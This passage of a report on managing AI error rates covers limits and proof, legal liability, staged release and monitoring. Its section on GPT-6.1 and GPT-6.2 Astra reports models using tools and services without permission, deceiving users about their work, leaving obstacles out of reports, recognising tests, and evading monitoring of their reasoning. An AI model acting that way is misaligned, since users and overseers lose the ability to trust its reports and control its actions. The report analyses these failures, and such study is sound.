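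The framework lets a team get round this by setting both a price and a limit for the same type of error. The bank may be unable to say what a severe error costs in full, but it might be confident that the cost is at least $5,000, since victims of fraud often lose more than that. At that minimum price, the second check would be worthwhile, because it costs about $4,400 per severe error prevented. The hard limit would still apply, so even if the minimum price were much too low, the bank could not use it to justify more than 20 severe errors.

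### Limits per answer and in total

Abbas and colleagues set their limits per request, so a feature could do more harm as its use grows without exceeding its limit. The bank's 20 severe errors in 100,000 questions correspond to a limit of 0.02%, which would allow 200 severe errors in a million questions.

The extra severe errors aren't always a reason to object. If staff would otherwise have answered the extra 900,000 questions, they would have made 180 severe errors, so customers would be no worse off. But an assistant that replies in seconds probably attracts questions that customers wouldn't have waited on the phone to ask. Some of those customers would otherwise have asked a general chatbot, which might have been worse, while others would have done nothing and come to no harm. The bank needs to know what customers would have done without the assistant before it can say whether the extra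 severe errors are acceptable.

A fixed limit on the number of severe errors also has problems. If the limit were 20 a month at any volume, a bank answering a million questions a month would need a severe error rate of 0.002% or lower, a tenth of its staff's rate. It might have to turn customers away, even if they would get worse advice elsewhere. The limit would also allow ten small banks 200 severe errors a month between them, but one large bank with the same customers only 20.

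A limit per answer is also a poor measure of the risk to one person, which depends on how many questions they ask and which ones. At a severe error rate of 0.02% per answer, someone who asks 100 average questions a year has about a 2% chance of receiving a severe error that year. People in debt or leaving a violent partner ask more of the sensitive questions, so their risk is higher.

The bank can use both kinds of limit. The limit per answer stops it from offering customers something more dangerous than they have now. The limit on the total can set the point at which the bank has to decide again, using new figures for where the questions come from and who is getting hurt. The total seems more important for features that create a new activity instead of replacing an old one, such as generating pictures of real people, because most of the harm would not happen without the feature.

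### Proving that a feature meets its limit

The staff's 16.2 severe errors leave room for 3.8 among the assistant's 91,000 answers, or about one in 24,000. By the rule of three, the bank would have to grade about 72,000 answers and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the assistant's rate is no higher than that. At two minutes per answer and $60 an hour, the grading would cost $144,000, less than half of what the bank expects to save in a month.

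The assistant would probably fail this test even if the bank's estimate were exactly right. At 3.4 severe errors in 91,000 answers, 72,000 answers would contain 2.7 on average, and the chance of their containing none, as the test requires, is only about 7%. For an 80% chance of passing, the assistant would have to make about 0.3 severe errors a month, less than a tenth of the estimate. A test that allowed some errors would need to be far larger, because it would have to distinguish the estimated 3.4 errors a month from the limit of 3.8. The bank would have to grade about 5.5 million answers, or five years of the assistant's traffic, for even a 50% chance of confirming that the assistant meets the limit.

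A strict demand for proof would keep the assistant off the market permanently, and a sceptic could say that a limit nobody can verify has no practical use. Several methods can provide better evidence from fewer tests.

One option is to focus testing on sensitive topics, where most of the risk is. Before filtering, 4.8 of the assistant's 6.8 severe errors come from the 1,000 sensitive questions that the router misses. At that rate, 5,000 test questions on sensitive topics should produce about 24 severe errors, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.7%. The bank should write many of these questions in the indirect style that the router tends to miss, since those are the ones that will reach the assistant.

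Another option is to make some errors impossible by design. If the assistant has no access to customers' addresses, it can't reveal one from the bank's records, and an engineer can confirm this by checking which systems the assistant is connected to. This works well for preventing leaks and unauthorised payments, but not bad advice, because the assistant can give that just by generating text.

The bank can also make room under the limit by reducing staff errors, which may be the easiest way to show that the assistant is safe enough. The second check on the routed answers would cut severe staff errors from 16.2 to 8.1 and raise the assistant's allowance from 3.8 to 11.9. Confirming that the assistant is within this allowance would take about 23,000 clean answers, and it would have about a 42% chance of producing them if the estimate is right.

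Finally, the bank should check its figure of 20 for the staff. If the count comes from complaints, it probably leaves out severe errors that customers never noticed or were too ashamed to report.

None of this is as certain as the formula makes it seem. A sensible reading is that the bank should reject any arrangement whose best estimate is clearly over the limit. If the estimate is under the limit but unproven, the bank should expose only as many customers as it could justify if the estimate turned out to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues are similarly cautious about their score. They say a good one doesn't make a harm acceptable, and shows only that somebody has written down the assumptions, which others can then dispute.

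### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to be its best. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It was an *agent* model, meaning it could carry out tasks by operating software and websites. OpenAI had expected it to be considerably better than GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially at working without human help.

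*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises an interview with the Journal in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for the cancellation. The model went beyond its assigned tasks, using outside tools and services without asking permission. It also showed "higher levels of deception", misleading people about what it had and hadn't done.

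The second fault makes the first much more dangerous. A user can often fix a wrongly cancelled order if the agent reports it, but has no reason to check if the agent reports that it cancelled nothing. In the expression for expected harm, deception raises the chance that every other kind of error goes uncaught. It also weakens human review, because reviewers often rely on the agent's account of its work.

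Jain described OpenAI's standard as a balance, although the company's decision to give up a more capable model because of how it behaved resembles a hard limit. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes her as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI wants a model that stays within its task but doesn't give up at the first obstacle. An agent that asks permission for every click is safe but nearly useless, much like the voice system that kept its risk score low by asking questions on most calls.

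RADE can accommodate both ideas. Unnecessary questions waste the user's time, so they belong in the sum, where a more persistent agent can score better. Unauthorised access to somebody else's system should fall under a limit because it harms people who never agreed to the risk. Jain's reasons don't show whether OpenAI separated the two this way. Gangwar's account gives no measured rates or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether extra capability would have changed the decision and how much it would have taken.

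OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of GPT-6.1's predecessors that measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its live version, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The 0% result doesn't rule out rare failures, but it means customers already had a model that did well on a test of the behaviour that worried OpenAI about GPT-6.1.

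Holding back therefore did customers little harm, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvement. Penda's patients or the benefits charity's clients would have had to manage without any assistant. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful. Its agents had recently breached an Australian health statistics site and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, as Kobie notes, and another incident so soon would have been hard to explain.

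OpenAI released a successor about seven weeks later. The safety document for that release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what people intend), but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. That makes any limit harder to verify, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does for customers.

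Leaving obstacles out of a report seems like a form of the dishonesty for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may have considered it rarer or less harmful. GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had, in another way. Mowshowitz notes that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. To tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, an outsider would need both models' rates on the same tests and the limit OpenAI had set before it saw the results.

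## Who bears the errors and who is legally responsible

The bank in the worked example counted what wrong answers cost its customers. A company that counts only its own losses can reach the opposite decision about the same feature.

### The company's loss and total harm

Suppose a washing machine maker replaces its phone support with an AI repair assistant and saves $300,000 a year. The assistant's bad advice ruins 1,000 more $600 machines a year than the phone staff's did. Most owners never connect the breakdown with the advice, and the company replaces only one ruined machine in 20.

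| | Effect on the company | Effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Support costs saved | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Ruined machines | −$30,000 | −$600,000 |
| Result per year | +$270,000 | −$300,000 |

The company would launch this feature, although it does more harm than good. The company may even profit from the harm, since some owners will buy their next machine from it.

Advice written for businesses can encourage this mistake. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* lists the harms from an airline chatbot's error as the refund, legal fees, bad press and lost goodwill, all of which fall on the airline. The law firm mentions elsewhere that wrong medical advice could injure patients, but a team that counted only the listed harms would approve the repair assistant.

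A company's loss from an error can also be far larger than the harm to other people. Foley & Lardner recall that Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value, though the mistake hurt hardly anyone except shareholders. If a company sets its priorities by its own losses, it will work harder to prevent embarrassing errors than harmful ones.

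The gap is often widest for people who never used the feature, because they can't get a refund or take their business elsewhere. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives the example of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom Google's AI summary falsely identified as a sex offender. MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario.

### Fewer errors, but different victims

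Suppose 100 homeowners a year hire an incompetent builder they found online, and each suffers $10,000 of damage. A search engine adds AI summaries that steer people away from bad builders, and this damage stops. But the summaries also wrongly accuse 50 competent builders a year, each of whom loses $10,000 in idle weeks and legal bills. Total annual harm falls from $1,000,000 to $500,000, but the competent builders bear all of the remaining harm, though they never chose to use the summaries.

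On the aggregate-benefit view, the search engine should launch, because a builder's $10,000 matters no more than a homeowner's. Its defenders can add that people who didn't know whether they would be homeowners or builders would want the summaries, since they halve the number of victims. The strongest reply is that the builders do know, and that the summaries raise their risk from zero while giving them none of the money the homeowners save.

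Others think the search engine may launch only if the people it harms have agreed to the risk or receive compensation. Requiring consent from everyone would give each builder a veto, and no newspaper or review site could operate under that rule. Withholding the summaries also leaves 100 homeowners with damage they didn't agree to. The point about homeowners is weaker for anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, because the search engine would cause the false accusations but not the bad building work.

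Compensation is more practical than consent. The homeowners save $1,000,000, so $500,000 of it could repay the builders in full and still leave a gain of $500,000. On the aggregate view, the launch is acceptable even if nobody pays the builders, which seems wrong when the savings could cover their losses. But a builder who loses customers may never learn why, and money can't fully repair some harms, such as a false accusation of a sex crime.

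Schneier and Sanders want companies to be liable for what their AI systems state, as they would be for human writers. They accept that this could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. That would be a good result for the repair assistant, which destroys more than it saves. But liability works best when the company can also charge for the good its feature does. If the search engine earned only $200,000 from the builder summaries and had to pay $500,000 in compensation, it would withdraw them, and total harm would double.

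### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake involves Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada customer whose grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver, and its chatbot said that people who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought flights there and back for C$1,640.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

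The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer as *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another.

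The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving no information about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't produce. The case therefore doesn't show how a tribunal would treat a company that presented its test results and explained why it had accepted the remaining errors. But it suggests that having correct information elsewhere on the site is a weak defence.

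### False statements about other people

People who sued over false statements an AI feature made about them to someone else have had mixed success. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

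Tedone (2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling against Walters. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Walters hadn't shown either that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered recoverable damage. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make things up. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the court replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took". Walters also didn't rebut OpenAI's expert evidence about its efforts to reduce errors, so a better-prepared claimant might have more success.

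A German court was much stricter a year later. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had described a publishing house as known for dubious business practices and subscription traps, apparently by confusing it with unrelated companies. In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because it combined the sources in a new way and made claims that none of them contained.

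The Munich order didn't require proof that Google was at fault, so evidence of careful testing would not have prevented it. A claim for damages would usually require such proof. Google had also failed to check the overview against its sources after the publishers complained, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. Connor reported for DW that Google planned to appeal.

Days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the judges thought users understood the results as summaries of other people's websites. The two courts applied different areas of law, so their rulings don't directly conflict, but they disagree about who is making the statements in a summary.

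In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), filmmaker and activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements from August to October 2025 in which Google's AI allegedly invented serious misconduct. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. Starbuck had complained publicly since 2023, and Google's legal department received two written notices before the first of the 22 statements. In July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, partly because those notices might show that Google knew about the problem and did nothing.

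At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim could possibly succeed. The court hadn't seen the notices, and it provisionally accepted Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI produced output saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that the complaint otherwise treats the AI as unreliable. Starbuck could still lose once both sides produce evidence.

### The Hand formula

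The Georgia court judged OpenAI by whether it had taken reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula for this in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

**B < P × L**

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. When a feature already has some protections, the useful comparison is between the burden of one more precaution and the expected loss it would prevent.

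In the worked example, the bank's second check costs about $4,400 for each severe error it prevents. If each of those errors costs its victim at least $5,000, omitting the check would be negligent under the formula, even though the bank meets its hard limit without it. A court may therefore find a company's care unreasonable even if the company meets the limit it set for itself.

L includes other people's losses as well as the company's. Suppose a $100,000 check would save half of the machines that are being ruined. The washing machine company would save only $15,000 itself, but the check would prevent $300,000 of damage in total, so under the formula the company should pay for it. In practice, courts seldom have such exact figures, and they also consider what other companies in the industry do. Goldman's blog points out that considering industry practice favours OpenAI, which is large enough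 to set the standard, over smaller companies with fewer resources.

### How a documented error rate cuts both ways

A written error rate helps a company show that it looked for problems and chose its precautions with the results in mind. It also helps a claimant, who can use the company's own figure for P and no longer has to prove that the company could foresee the error. If the Washington Post's AI podcast had attributed a damaging invented quote to someone, that person's lawyer would have asked for the internal tests in which most scripts failed.

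A company that doesn't measure its error rate can still be negligent for failing to discover what reasonable testing would have shown, and without records it has little evidence that it took care, as Air Canada found. The most damaging record is probably one of a cheap, effective fix that the team rejected without giving a reason. A team should write down which precautions it considered, what each would cost and prevent, and why it left some out.

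Knowing that some outputs will be wrong is also different from knowing that a particular output is wrong. An analysis from AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that Walters offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the statement about him was probably false. Starbuck claims he warned Google about specific false statements, and the Munich publishers did warn it. Once somebody reports a specific falsehood, a low average error rate is a poor excuse for repeating it. The team's monitoring after launch needs to include someone who can check the complaint and block the statement.

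### When an AI feature counts as a product

Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a lawsuit by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI. The company argued that its app was software and not a tangible good. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let the case continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect came from its design.

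Liability could depend on whether courts treat an error as a problem with an answer's content or with the product's design. One wrong dose looks like a content problem, but a dose assistant that never checks its answers against the hospital's maximum looks badly designed. Google argued in May 2026 that product liability doesn't suit chatbots' changing outputs at all, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

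Pending cases may settle the question. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combines several suits against OpenAI, and National Law Review reports that the claimants accuse the company of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a claim closer to an ordinary wrong answer, in which the pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

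The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not negligence. A court can presume a defect if the company has withheld relevant evidence or broken a mandatory safety rule. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so a company that rents a model from a supplier can't simply refer injured people to that supplier.

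The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not damage to a reputation or a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. A patient injured by the dose assistant could claim under it, but the builders in the thought experiment would have to rely on other law.

### Duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include those used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Providers of these systems must identify foreseeable risks, test against thresholds they set beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override or stop it. These requirements are close to a legal duty to assess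 residual harm before launch, but they aren't in force yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, apart from the postponed duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material |
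| 9 December 2026 | Revised product liability rules, for products put on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI covered by EU product safety law, such as some medical devices |

The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk because it only answers questions, but a system that scored the same customers for loans would be. The dose assistant would probably count as a medical device and fall under the 2028 date. Orrick notes that stand-alone systems already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch before the December 2027 deadline, which leaves them less time to test.

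The bans that apply from 2 December 2026 can also affect general image generators. They cover systems designed to make the prohibited images, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such images are foreseeable and users can reproduce them. A team would struggle to argue that these images were unforeseeable if its own tests had produced them.

Complying with the AI Act doesn't rule out a lawsuit. The Munich court noted that the act's complaint procedure exists alongside people's other legal remedies.

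US regulators have turned to consumer protection law. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's chatbot often gives harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports suits by eight other states that month. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in these suits.

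Texas has also challenged a published error rate. Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patient records, advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 1 per 100,000. The state's attorney general said this was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure it advertised. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, by the rule of three, and a grader who reliably detects such errors.

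### What warnings achieve

Many companies put a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" beside every answer. If one reader in ten checks the answer because of the warning, and every check catches the error, the warning prevents at most a tenth of the harm.

Knowing in general that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to protect people very well. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI and still did worse when its advice was wrong. More specific warnings appear to work better. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Showing physicians a traffic-light signal for each case, together with the model's benchmark accuracy, also improved their diagnoses. The same warning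 under every answer gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

Courts disagree about how far warnings shift responsibility. The Georgia court counted them in OpenAI's favour, but Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had good reason to distrust this answer. The Delaware court declined to judge Google's warnings without evidence of what users had seen. Google told the Munich court that users know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a user's ability to check a statement doesn't usually remove liability for it, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

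Under the revised EU directive, a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning also doesn't get consent from people like MacIsaac, because only the user sees it. It may protect them a little if it makes readers more sceptical, but a quick way to get a false statement removed would probably help them more.

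## Releasing in stages and monitoring live use

A staged release lets a team measure a feature's live error rate while limiting the harm from errors. Suppose a travel agency has built an assistant to answer 100,000 questions a month about bookings, luggage and entry rules. An error is serious if it could make someone miss a trip. The agency's staff make serious errors in 1% of their answers, and the agency expects the assistant to do about as well. If the assistant's true rate is 2%, a full launch would cause 1,000 more serious errors a month than staff would make, while a launch to 1% of customers would cause 10 more.

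### Four stages

The agency can start by running the assistant in *shadow mode*, in which it drafts an answer to each real question but customers receive only the staff's answers. Graders can compare the two answers to each question, which gives the agency the assistant's error rate on real requests and the staff's error rate as a baseline. Penda Health did something similar for the comparison group in its first study of AI Consult.

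Shadow mode can't show whether customers would notice a mistake, because they never see the drafts. It is a poor test of conversations, since customers' follow-up questions respond to what the staff wrote. The engineers also have to disconnect the assistant from the booking system, or it could change real bookings unsupervised. The agency could move to the next stage once the assistant makes serious errors no more often than staff do in a graded sample of the same questions.

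Staff can then use the assistant themselves, which software companies call *dogfooding*. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) quotes a study of Facebook's mobile apps that described dogfooding and feedback from early customers as "critical to maintaining release quality". Staff can hold whole conversations, try to break the assistant and report confusing screens. But they know the agency's rules and vocabulary, so they may see a quite different error rate than customers would. The agency could reasonably move on once engineers have fixed every serious fault the staff found and the fallback works, including at night.

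Releasing the assistant to 1% of customers shows how people react to it, such as whether they act on wrong answers and how often they ask to speak to a person. The agency should choose these customers at random, because volunteers may be unusually comfortable with AI. A small release will probably miss rare errors and seasonal questions, and it won't attract many people who want to make the assistant fail. To expand the release, the agency needs a good result from a large enough sample, with the sample size and pass mark set in advance.

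As the agency releases the assistant to more customers, such as 10% and then 50%, rarer errors start to appear and it finds out whether its staff can cope with the handovers. Harm that takes months to develop can still go unnoticed. The agency also loses its comparison group as the share approaches 100%, so it could leave a few percent of customers without the assistant for a while. Before each increase, it should check again that the assistant makes serious errors no more often than staff do, that no group of customers is doing much worse, and that staff can clear the queue.

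These conditions protect customers only if failing one of them stops the release. The Washington Post launched its AI podcasts even though most of the scripts had failed in three rounds of tests. A trial also needs an end date, or it can turn into a full launch that nobody decided on. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* limits pilots of AI scribes to four months.

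### How many answers to check

Suppose the agency wants to widen the release if the assistant's serious error rate is 1% and withdraw it if the rate is 2%. It could grade 1,600 answers and widen the release if no more than 22 contain a serious error. At a 1% rate, the assistant would average 16 serious errors and fail this test about 6% of the time. At a 2% rate, it would average 32 and pass about 4% of the time.

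With 1% of customers, the assistant gives about 33 answers a day, so collecting 1,600 takes 48 days. With 10% of customers, it takes five days. Grading the answers takes more time. At two minutes each, one person can grade about 200 in a working day, so the whole sample takes eight working days. The assistant keeps answering customers during that time.

| | 1% of customers | 4% of customers | 10% of customers |
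|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | 33 | 133 | 333 |
| Days until the grader has checked 1,600 | 48 | 12 | 10 |
| Serious errors customers receive by then, at a 2% rate | 32 | 32 | 67 |

Releasing to 10% of customers gives a result only two days sooner than releasing to 4%, but does twice as much harm if the assistant is bad. The agency should therefore release to about as many customers as its graders can keep up with.

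Measuring rarer errors takes much larger samples. It takes about 16,000 graded answers to tell an error rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, and about 160,000 to tell 0.01% from 0.02%. A small release therefore can't confirm that a feature meets a very low hard limit like the bank's. If the agency doesn't already know its staff's error rate, it needs about 3,200 answers from the staff and 3,200 from the assistant to detect the same difference. All these figures assume accurate graders and independent answers.

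### Why stopping at the first good result misleads

The agency will want to look at the results before the sample is complete. Suppose it releases the assistant to 1% of customers, calculates the cumulative error rate every evening, and widens the release the first time that rate is 1% or lower. If the assistant's true rate is 2%, there is a 51% chance that the first day's 33 answers contain no serious errors and the agency widens the release that evening. Checking again on later evenings would raise the chance of wrongly widening the release to more than 60%, compared with 4% if the agency waited for the planned sample of 1,600.

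Error rates in small samples vary a lot, and the agency stops only when they happen to look good. Using a standard statistical test at each check doesn't solve this problem. If two versions are equally good, and a team runs a test with a 5% chance of a false positive at 20 evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result, it will get a false positive about 25% of the time.

*Sequential testing* lets a team check the results as often as it likes, because the rule for stopping takes the repeated checks into account. In a version that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the agency calculates how much better a 2% rate explains the results than a 1% rate does:

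**ratio = 2ˢ × (0.98 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ**

Here *s* is the number of serious errors so far and *n* is the number of other answers. Each serious error doubles the ratio, because one is twice as likely at a 2% rate as at a 1% rate. Every other answer lowers the ratio by about 1%. The agency withdraws the assistant if the ratio reaches 19 and widens the release if it falls to 1/19. The upper limit is 95% divided by 5%, and the lower limit is its inverse. Together they keep the chance of each wrong decision to about 5%.

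| Serious errors so far | Widen once the number of graded answers reaches | Withdraw if the number of graded answers is no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | |
| 5 | 637 | 56 |
| 10 | 983 | 402 |
| 20 | 1,676 | 1,095 |

If the true rate is 1% or 2%, this method needs between 750 and 900 answers on average, about half the fixed sample. It can need many more if the true rate is between those values, so the agency should also set a maximum number. Clinical trials often use a simpler approach, with a few planned checks that each require stronger evidence than a single final test would.

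Stopping early because of bad results is less of a problem, since a false alarm usually causes only some delay. A single answer that could get someone badly hurt may justify a pause on the first day, whatever the ratio.

### A monitoring plan

After the full launch, the assistant gives about 23,000 answers a week, and one full-time grader can check 1,000 of them. The agency could divide those checks among three samples and add automatic signals.

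| Signal | What the agency does | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Grades 500 answers a week | Rare errors and those the grader doesn't recognise |
| High-severity topics | Grades 300 extra answers about entry rules | Serious errors on topics nobody expected |
| Language and user group | Grades 200 extra answers to small groups | Errors affecting groups the agency doesn't record |
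| Fixed test set | Reruns the same questions after every model or prompt change | Errors on new kinds of question |
| Complaints | Traces each complaint to the answer that caused it | Errors that customers can't see |
| Guardrail and handover rates | Tracks them across all requests | Errors that pass every guardrail |

The random sample measures the overall error rate most directly, but it is slow to show a change. At the expected rate of 1%, a weekly sample of 500 answers contains five serious errors on average. If the agency investigates whenever it finds ten or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the true rate doubles, the agency has a 54% chance of noticing each week. By the time it notices, customers will have received more than 400 extra serious errors on average.

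Extra sampling helps when serious errors are concentrated in a few topics. Suppose entry rules account for 10% of questions but half of the serious errors. The random sample includes only about 50 of these questions, so adding 300 more gives a much better estimate of their error rate. To calculate the overall rate, the agency then has to weight each topic's rate by its share of all questions. Simply combining the 800 answers would give a serious error rate of 2.5% instead of 1%.

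Small groups need extra sampling for the same reason. If 3% of customers write in Portuguese, a random sample of 500 answers contains about 15 in Portuguese. If 5% of all Portuguese answers were seriously wrong, those 15 would include no serious errors almost half the time. People who find the assistant useless may also stop using it, and then no sample will include them. NHS England asks health services to check that scribes work for people with different accents, and to watch for groups who hesitate to seek care because they object to scribes.

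Versions are easy to compare on the fixed test set because each answers the same questions. The agency should rerun the set every week, since its supplier may change the model without saying so. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could record only the dates of the notes. But test sets go out of date as entry rules change, and engineers can end up adjusting the prompt to suit the test questions.

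Complaints help identify errors that customers notice. A traveller who can't board a flight because of a wrong answer will probably complain, though perhaps weeks after asking the question. But complaints, like appeals, miss errors that customers never discover, so a fall in complaints doesn't prove that the assistant has improved.

Guardrail and handover rates cover every request and can reveal a fault within minutes. A sudden rise in handovers might mean the document search has broken. A fall is harder to interpret, because either the answers have improved or a guardrail has stopped working. The agency can tell which by regularly sending known bad answers through the guardrail.

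Standard measures can all look normal while the feature gets worse. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey of seven types of failure in AI agents, in which no standard measure detected more than two of the types. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Promote, hold or roll back

A team can also use a test set to decide automatically what happens to each new version. Maiorano built such a gate for a marketing analytics assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no outside users yet. The gate promotes a version that meets all five thresholds, rolls back one that falls below 70% of any threshold, and holds the rest for engineers to examine.

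| Measure | Threshold to promote | Roll back below | First two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 56% | 100% |
| Context kept in long conversations | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 97% |
| Answers with a source where one is needed | 80% | 56% | 50% |
| Response time for 95% of answers | Under 15 seconds | | 8.5 and 12.3 seconds |

The gate ran 38 times over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, while the test set grew from 59 questions to 133. The first two runs returned rollback, the other 36 returned promote, and none returned hold. In the two rollback runs, the assistant completed every task but gave a source for only half of the answers that needed one. Without the measure for sources, the gate would have promoted both versions, which is a good reason to give each important fault its own threshold.

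The study is much weaker evidence that the gate makes releases safe. Maiorano reports that no promoted version led to a rollback in later runs, but the same gate judged those runs. Two people graded 60 test answers without seeing the gate's results. The first agreed with the gate on 67% of the answers. The second agreed on 63%, which was no better than chance. A model grader found faults such as invented product features in 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed. The gate had failed the other 20, 16 of them only because they were too slow.

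The thresholds also wouldn't suit a riskier feature. A version that failed a third of its safety tests would be put on hold instead of rejected, and the gate promoted versions that failed 4% of them. Maiorano suggests requiring a pass rate of at least 99% in healthcare. The published pseudocode treats higher numbers as better on every measure, so a team that copied it exactly would reject versions for answering too quickly. A set of 133 questions can show a large drop in quality but not a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%, which would add only one or two errors on average.

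### Error budgets

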